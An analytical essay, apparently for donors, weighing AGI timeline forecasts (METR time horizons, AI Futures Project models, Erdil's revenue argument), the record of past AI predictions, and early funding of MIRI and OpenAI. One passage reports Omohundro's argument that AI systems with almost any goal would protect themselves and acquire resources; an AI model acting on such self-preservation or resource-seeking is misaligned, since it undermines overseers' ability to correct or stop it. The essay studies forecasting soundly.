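An earlier calculation of this kind gave a date near the bottom of that column. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed a doubling time of 170 days and put month-long tasks at 80% reliability four years away. The author wasn't very confident in this estimate, because growth in computing power would probably slow towards the end of those four years, while progress could speed up as systems became more general.

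The starting point of the calculation is also uncertain. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. If the horizon doubles every four months, a true value of 5 hours would put the month-long horizon in October 2027, and a true value of 66 hours would have put it in July 2026. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do to estimate its horizon, and when the model fails few of them, a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. METR itself called values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, and the extrapolation is above 16 hours after the first few months.

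METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and it published updated measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

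If Astra's time horizon of "about a working week" means 40 hours, its September release almost exactly matches the four-month doubling trend from Opus 4.6. If the horizon then doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in April 2027. The match gives the trend some support, but "about a working week" is a rounded, second-hand figure, and METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

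The more serious doubt is whether the horizon applies to work that a program can't check. Developers can most easily train models by reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's tasks are of that type. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in the November update that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models could therefore reach a month-long horizon on checkable tasks in 2027 and still fail at much shorter tasks that only an expert can judge.

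### The automated coder, 2028 or 2030

The AI Futures Project uses METR's trend to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, its term for an AI that a company would keep over its whole coding staff if it had to choose. Its model combines growth in effective compute, much as Cotra's did, with a feedback effect in which AI helps write the software that improves AI. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model estimates when developers will have enough effective compute to reach it.

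In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, after METR changed its tasks and measured new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

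Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 9.3 doublings. At a constant four months each, these would take 37 months from May 2026 and end in June 2029, not mid-2028. To get an earlier date, a forecaster has to expect the doublings to get faster, which the AI Futures Project calls superexponential growth.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings take 25 months and end in June 2028. After two doublings, this curve is less than two weeks ahead of the one with a constant doubling time, and METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish them. By the end, the gap is a year. If the shortening continued, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, which would never happen with a constant doubling time.

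A critic who writes as titotal attacked an earlier version of the model in 2025. He argued that its authors had assumed superexponential growth with almost no evidence, chosen one formula for it when others would serve equally well, and overridden their own curve fitted to benchmark scores with guesses. He thought that a modeller with enough freedom to choose could build models that fit the same few data points but predict very different futures.

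Lifland answered for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, admitted that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not represent the model's typical results, and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They still defended assuming such growth, saying that at some point longer tasks should stop being much harder. An AI that could carry out a 100-year project would probably need to learn little more to carry out a 1,000-year one, while going from one-day projects to ten-day ones might require many new skills. They also argued that leaving out a likely effect because nobody can measure it yet would make the forecast worse.

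That defence is partly reasonable, because any forecaster has to assume something about the doubling time, and treating it as constant is also an assumption. But the forecasters gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, and conceded that the chance would be much lower, though still above 10%, for someone confident that growth was not inherently superexponential. Lifland agreed that having so many adjustable numbers was a reason to distrust the forecast. It is best read as the judgment of a few well-informed people who used calculations to keep their beliefs consistent.

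In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions", and added two methods that depend on it less. The project prefers the one based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

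The threshold hardly matters in this method. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds about three and a half months. Today's uplift matters far more, and nobody knows it well:

- A METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030.
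- Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, and people probably overestimate how much a tool helps them. Starting from 4 moves the date to autumn 2027.

The evidence for the doubling time is no better. It comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier figure is the median from a group selected for using Anthropic's coding tool heavily, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so part of the rise may come from the change in respondents and averaging method. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is much longer than the surveys imply because he gave weight to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

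The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weak support, because the same people chose the numbers for every method, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their overall forecasts became only slightly earlier. The third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%.

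The AI Futures Project had not published another timelines update on its blog by 24 November. In an interview summary, Rodriguez and Cox give Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. He now gives 2027 for an intelligence explosion, so his forecast has moved earlier again.

### The case for decades

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. His first objection was to extrapolating from benchmark scores, which can rise quickly without showing how much of people's work AI can do. No benchmark measures the automation of all remote work. He preferred revenue trends because customers pay for what a system does for them, and he used the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry.

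Erdil estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do remotely, and assumed that AI would have automated this work once annual revenue reached that amount. Nvidia's revenue would get there in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent percentage rate, but would take centuries if it kept growing by the same number of dollars each quarter. Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

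Even that moderate slowdown makes a large difference. Suppose seven doublings remain and the next takes a year. Without a slowdown, the seven take seven years in total. If the growth rate falls by 30% after each one, the second takes 1.4 years and the seventh takes eight and a half, for a total of 26 years. Erdil cited the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

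The slowdown has not yet appeared in the leading developers' revenue. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, though the project's forecasters expect this growth to slow soon. Much of their disagreement with Erdil is about how high revenue has to go. Their threshold is the revenue of one company whose AI has replaced its programmers, while his is enough revenue to replace every remote worker in the world. Both could be right, since an automated coder could arrive in 2028 and full automation in 2045 if the coder did little to speed up everything else.

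Erdil gave two reasons to expect that automating AI research would do little to speed up progress. AI researchers need to run experiments, which take computing power and data, so a company with a million automated programmers and the same number of chips would soon have most of the programmers waiting for results. He also thought the remaining abilities would take a lot of computing power to automate. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the multi-step online research that AI agents now do. By his estimate, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 did about as much computation as four million human brains. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months without a large increase in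 computing power.

Whether research by AI can keep accelerating on its own depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software also doubles the rate at which AI systems do research. If each doubling of efficiency needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it takes three quarters as long. Starting from four months, the doublings take four months, three months, just over two months and so on, and efficiency grows without limit within 16 months. If each doubling needs two and a half times as much research as the last, it takes a quarter longer, and progress slows unless the developer adds more chips or people. Erdil's point about experiments makes the slowing case more likely, because twice as many AI researchers sharing the same chips do less than twice as much research.

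A company can therefore move much faster with AI's help without setting off an intelligence explosion. METR's report that development at Anthropic is going about twice as fast shows that the feedback exists, but not that each gain makes the next one come sooner, because a useful tool that everyone has now adopted could produce the same gain.

Data from inside the companies also suggest that the feedback may be weaker than the time-horizon trend implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR's trend and the AI 2027 scenario with figures published by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the systems handled much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggested. The length of task that AI could do with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast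 implied, so the gap was widening.

If Naam is right, forecasts that turn a time horizon directly into a date for automated research are too early, because the feedback depends on what AI can do in a real laboratory. His evidence is better than a benchmark for this purpose, but it covers only four months. Staff may also give a new model harder and vaguer work as soon as it can handle the old work, which would hide some of the improvement. He used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR reported the twofold speed-up and which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

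### As fast as technically feasible

All of these calculations describe what developers could do if nothing stopped them. Cotra did not try to model events that might halt AI research. The AI Futures Project had been unclear about this, and its forecasters had not all assumed the same thing. Since August 2026 they have stated that their dates are conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it.

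A donor therefore has to lower these probabilities to allow for a slowdown. The LEAP panel's 2050 date needed the same kind of correction, but these forecasters have not published the chance of a slowdown, so the donor has to estimate it.

The chance of a slowdown is not negligible, since developers paused some of their training in 2026. A pause of a few weeks moves the forecast dates by only a few weeks, but governments or companies could agree to something much longer. Kokotajlo and his colleagues advocate this themselves in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the plan would replace the race between developers with roughly a decade of slower and more open development. A four-year research project starting at the end of 2026 would finish more than two years after Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, but with a decade-long slowdown it would finish with years to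 spare.

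## How earlier forecasts turned out

It is too early to check the forecasts in the last section, but people have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the foundation where Cotra later worked, Muehlhauser (2016) set out to test the common view that AI has been repeatedly overhyped, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well.

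### Ninety-five dates

Much of the argument about past forecasts is based on one collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 predictions in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

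Armstrong first turned each prediction into a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that. He didn't adjust the dates of people who had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, so the 95 dates do not all refer to the same achievement.

The predictors disagreed widely, often by fifty years or more. They most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One suggested explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work sound relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career. The predictions gave little support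 to another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test this theory fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the predictions to be poor, based on research into when experts have good judgment. Experts do best when they soon find out whether they were right, and when they can break a problem into parts and judge each one. Someone who predicts AGI in 2040 may get no feedback for decades. Predictors could have broken the problem down, as Cotra later did, but a surprising number did not try, and some openly relied on their feelings.

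AI is also hard to forecast because it might need new ideas as well as more work. Managers can often estimate how long a large but familiar project will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Many predictors worked out when computers would match the brain's processing power and predicted that AI would arrive then, which assumes that no new ideas are needed.

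### The spreadsheet error

The most damaging claim in the 2012 paper was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this claim rested on a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The spreadsheet recorded how each predictor had reached the prediction, not whether the predictor was an expert. The 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgment.

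An AI researcher who gave reasons for a forecast could therefore count as a non-expert, as Marcus Hutter did, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong then redid the comparison with AI Impacts' categories, which were based on people's fields.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
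|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are very small, but AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the collection to 65 predictions by removing duplicates and other doubtful entries. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom's poll also suggests that AGI researchers expect earlier dates.

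Most of the 2012 paper's conclusions still hold after the correction. The predictors still disagreed by decades, and the paper's reasons for expecting poor judgment did not depend on the spreadsheet. AI Impacts also found almost no relation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. Predictions still cluster around a wait of twenty years, but less strongly and mainly among AGI researchers and futurists.

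But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that most of the predictions came from the last decade or two covered by the collection, so they are little evidence of long-run trends. The cluster therefore does not establish that AI is "always twenty years away". Later surveys of AI researchers contradict the slogan, because the expected wait for HLMI did not stay constant but fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

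### What researchers expected in 1972

Some early predictions deserve their bad reputation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

Other famous examples are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found good reason to doubt the article, which also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Darrach, the journalist whom the spreadsheet had listed as an expert, wrote the article.

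A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI is a better guide to opinion at the time. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in 1973, and *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists the 63 answers about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty.

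The median answer in 1972 was fifty years, or 2022. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that this was a longer wait than respondents predicted in almost any survey over the next four decades. If AGI arrived in 2032, the 1972 median would be off by ten years out of sixty, which would be remarkably good given how little computers could do at the time.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper gives little detail about how the poll was conducted, and respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have picked fifty. The poll is still far better evidence than a few quotations. The MIRI collection, which had only eleven other predictions from before 1980, listed the whole poll as a single prediction, giving 63 researchers' answers the same weight as one person's prediction. It also accidentally listed the poll a second time under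 another title.

### Why optimists are easier to find

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why public statements favour early dates for AI. For example, people who expect AI within ten years have an urgent reason to write about it, and publishers have a reason to publish their predictions, while people who expect it in a century may never mention the subject.

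The way researchers collect predictions can add to the bias. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor bet that none would. The original MIRI collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's. This bias can arise even when the collector makes no mistake. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect AI before 2050 will mention it, since the others have no reason to.

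AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that this selection makes the median date in the statements less than a decade too early. The comparison was rough, with one survey's median two years earlier than that of the matching statements and another's 23 years later. It is therefore reasonable to add a few years to a forecast from a book or an interview, but not to move it from 2030 to 2080.

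In 1972, Michie and nine colleagues met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of their work. They predicted risks from machine intelligence but put off acting on them until the technology was more capable. Powell (2023) argues that their claim that it was "too early" to speculate was disingenuous. With a median forecast of fifty years, waiting was easy to defend on dates alone, but their position was weak because they didn't say when action should begin.

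### Five famous predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the mistaken claim about experts because Grace had not yet found the error. Its main contribution was five case studies, which do not depend on that claim.

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence", hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. They were probably the best-qualified people in the world, and they had divided the problem sensibly, but the work took decades. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted that the optimism would fade because computers could not handle ambiguity and context. He was right for the next few decades, but wrong to suggest that digital computers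 were close to their limits. A sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted the computer scientists over Dreyfus, so credentials were a poor guide to which side was closer to the truth.

Two of the other cases were arguments without dates. John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment was meant to show that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them. Armstrong and colleagues drew from it the prediction that the symbol-based AI of the time would fail, which it largely did. Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had shown that this could happen, but that he needed further assumptions to show it was likely.

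The last case was Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The researchers split its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers' verdicts were "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time. That is impressive for specific predictions made ten years ahead, but reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 in one case and 127 out of 147 in another. Forecasters' assessments of their own work need checking, though not all are so generous.

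### Marking recent forecasts

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median of 421 forecasts with the best scores AI systems had reached by the end of 2025.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
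| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too optimistic on one and too pessimistic on two. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the scores on SWE-bench and FrontierMath to about 72% and 24% before the survey closed, so some forecasters had a much easier task than the table suggests. The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. They also expected 2% of Americans to call computers and technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6%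 did.

These were mostly people who follow AI closely, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. A broader group was too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts, with 172 questions on AI, pandemics, climate and nuclear war, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of them. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall.

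On AI, however, the superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Those figures come from Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site, so they may contain errors. A low average also doesn't prove bias, because a forecaster who spreads 100% over many possible outcomes must give each a small share. But the low averages are consistent with the result of the institute's later panel, whose median forecast for software tasks at the end of 2026 had almost come true by May.

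*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred the other way, forecasting faster progress than occurred in its first year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a follow-up by the same team at the AI Futures Project, compares the actual pace of progress with the scenario's for each measurable prediction. Averaging the results by category, it concludes that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%, but the team used the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

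Progress on individual measures varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace in the published graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central run of the actual model, growth was slightly faster than predicted, at 104% of the pace.

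*AI 2027* placed the period from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it put the period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

That grade covers only 2025, and one of the scenario's claims for 2026 now looks more plausible than it did. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which is close to METR's very rough estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. The two measures differ and METR's is uncertain, but donors have a reason not to assume that progress is still at 65% of the scenario's pace.

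### What a good year's forecasting shows

The AI Digest survey suggests that donors can't settle on a date for AGI by finding the people who forecast 2025 best and adopting their timelines. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the tests than those with later dates, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

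A forecaster can predict every test score correctly and still be decades off on AGI, because forecasting AGI also depends on what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how to interpret them. Another year of accurate test forecasts from both wouldn't settle their disagreement. Revenue, Erdil's preferred measure, is more informative. It grew much faster in 2025 than even the survey's optimistic respondents expected, though one year of data can't show when that growth will slow.

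People who forecast test results can extend a recent trend, and they learn the result within a year. Armstrong and Sotala said that AGI forecasters lack this kind of feedback.

### Do failed predictions mean that AGI is far off?

As sceptics point out, many AGI predictions have proved too early and none has proved too late, but no prediction can prove too late until AGI arrives. A prediction of AGI by 1990 failed when that year passed without it, while a prediction of 2090 can prove too late only if AGI arrives before then. For now, every forecast known to be wrong will therefore have been too early, even if most forecasters expect AGI later than it will come.

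Errors in both directions are visible only in forecasts of things AI has already done. AI Digest's survey respondents underestimated AI performance on Cybench but overestimated it on SWE-bench, and Dreyfus underestimated what digital computers would eventually do. This record gives no reason to think that forecasts about AI always predict progress too early.

The failed forecasts justify some scepticism, because they show that clever, well-informed people can badly underestimate how hard the remaining problems are. Forecasts that repeat their reasoning should be moved later. But the failures mostly show that people's ranges were too narrow, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone using an AI timeline should dramatically increase its uncertainty.

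Wider uncertainty makes both early and late dates more likely. Suppose a forecaster's median is 20 years away, with an 80% chance that AGI arrives in between 10 and 40 years. She concludes from the record of earlier forecasts that she is overconfident, so she keeps the median and widens the range to between 5 and 80 years. If her probabilities form a bell curve on a scale where each doubling of the wait counts equally, the probability she gives to AGI taking more than 40 years rises from 10% to 26%, and the probability she gives to it arriving within five years rises from less than 1% to 10%.

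She could also move the median later to allow for the optimism of public forecasts. If she added eight years, most of the decade that AI Impacts suggested as an upper limit, and stretched the whole range in proportion, she would still put the chance of AGI within five years at about 6%. That is more than ten times her original estimate, even though her median is now later.

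## Paying for research and paying to build AI systems

A donor who takes early AGI seriously still has to choose what to fund. They can pay for research on how to make AI safe, or they can help build advanced AI in the hope that a careful developer will get there first or influence the others. Building costs far more, and safety research can be worth starting long before it makes sense to build a system. Early debates about the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) often failed to separate the two because the institute hoped to do both.

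### Half a million dollars of groundwork

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. One of its main research questions was how to build a machine that could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. Its staff also submitted papers to conferences, wrote books on rationality and ran a programme for visiting fellows.

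They described this as groundwork for later building a "friendly" AI, meaning an AGI whose goals are compatible with what people want. They said that project could cost several million dollars a year with the right theory and team. When Karnofsky asked whether they could do more with substantially more money, they said they had no immediate plans for it, though they liked to keep a small surplus for conferences and promising recruits. Even a donor who expected AGI within ten years therefore had little reason to give the institute a large extra donation in 2011.

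Karnofsky wanted evidence, such as patents or products that sold, that the institute had the right people. The staff replied that publishing knowledge of general use for building AGI could help someone else build an unfriendly AGI first. Karnofsky was sceptical and said that if the staff had unusual insights, they should be able to market harmless innovations in areas such as speech recognition and translation, which would earn money and prestige and test their abilities. The staff disagreed but said they might change their minds.

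Translation turned out to be a poor example of a harmless area. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and demonstrated it on translation. The institute was right that useful products and progress towards AGI are hard to separate. But its secrecy meant that donors couldn't tell whether it had any insights worth hiding.

### Karnofsky's case for withholding money

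Karnofsky had already written for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2011 he discussed its work with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, and with Dario Amodei. In the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky compared the institute's research to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn answered that he put his chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, so he felt like a man with a terminal disease, for whom an imperfect attempt at a cure was better than doing nothing. Amodei doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were the right concepts, and thought that research at a company such as Google might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system was.

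In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky set out three main objections. One was that an AGI pursuing a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because a small error in the goal, or in the proof that it was safe, could be catastrophic. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. He argued that almost all software works as a tool, that an AGI could too, and that people could then use it to help solve the remaining safety problems. His third objection was that better tools and a better understanding of AI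 would probably make the institute's theory irrelevant before AGI arrived.

Karnofsky also doubted whether AGI was close enough for the work to matter, but he listed this among his lesser objections. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been his only objections. His main reason for thinking the research premature was therefore its content, and an earlier date for AGI would not have removed that objection.

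He also complained that the institute had few impressive endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could later make grants to other organisations. He also thought withholding money would do more for the institute's mission than giving it, because it would give the institute an incentive to improve.

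Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, accepted that many of the complaints about its past competence were correct. The institute argued that designing a safe tool would take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. It added that agents would be more useful than tools, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent. In response to the concern that its research could prove irrelevant, the institute said it wanted to train experts who could judge which research would stay useful, and did not intend to rely on a single theory. A team of such experts would cost at least a few million dollars a year. The institute said it had lacked the money and people to start one, so it had concentrated on attracting supporters.

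Events have so far supported MIRI's view of agents. Developers first offered language models that answered questions, then let them run code and use computers because customers wanted work done for them. Karnofsky was more accurate about the theory. The systems developers later built learn from data and have no hand-written goal, so a method for specifying one has had little use, and MIRI has since wound down much of that research.

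### OpenAI and its first funders

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would do AI research itself. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it was starting partly because nobody could easily predict when human-level AI would come within reach. It said that when this happened, a leading laboratory should put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI's funders committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years.

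In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a GiveWell offshoot that Karnofsky now ran, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money would fund (*OpenAI General Support*, 2017). Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage promising alignment research.

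Open Philanthropy also thought AI safety would matter most if transformative AI arrived sooner than expected, within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. The combined forecast of AI researchers surveyed the year before gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, so Open Philanthropy was preparing for the early part of that distribution. It added that planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, and that a close relationship with a leading laboratory would be useful in more situations than any single line of research.

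Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, a research charity, $3.75 million over three years, one eighth of its grant to OpenAI (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, 2017). This was still a large increase on the $500,000 it had given MIRI the year before, despite strong reservations about the charity's research.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have helped it judge OpenAI's staff, but they also made its judgment harder for outsiders to trust.

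OpenAI soon needed more money than donors were giving. In February 2016 Sam Altman asked his co-chair, Elon Musk, for $20 million a year for three years (email collected by The Tech Emails). In December 2018 Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to emails OpenAI later published. Many of OpenAI's rivals belonged to companies with large cloud-computing businesses, so they didn't have to pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019).

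In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a company that could take investors' money and would be under the control of the nonprofit's board. The company capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, described that sum as very small compared with what OpenAI would need.

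Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 to build advanced AI and study its safety. Tallinn led the company's first investment round, of $124 million. Ten years earlier, he and Dario Amodei had argued about whether a charity that cost $500,000 a year was useful.

### What the $30 million changed

According to Fortune (2024), Musk gave OpenAI under $45 million while it was purely a nonprofit, and its other donors together gave over $90 million. Open Philanthropy's grant was thus roughly a fifth of the donations, which raises the question of whether OpenAI would have succeeded without it.

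In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky was essentially certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. He thought it would probably have turned to investors sooner, or its other funders would have given more. Another participant replied that progress in AI research depends partly on luck. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a breakthrough that attracts large investors.

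On those invented numbers, a $30 million grant that took a laboratory from $105 million to $135 million would raise its chance of at least one breakthrough from 65% to 74%. The first participant thought this exaggerated the effect, because investors often back a good team because of smaller results. He had seen a similar laboratory, Vicarious, raise several rounds this way. He also argued that OpenAI could have asked for more of the $1 billion its original funders had pledged. His account is more plausible than the urn, though he was defending the grant and the urn's author was questioning it.

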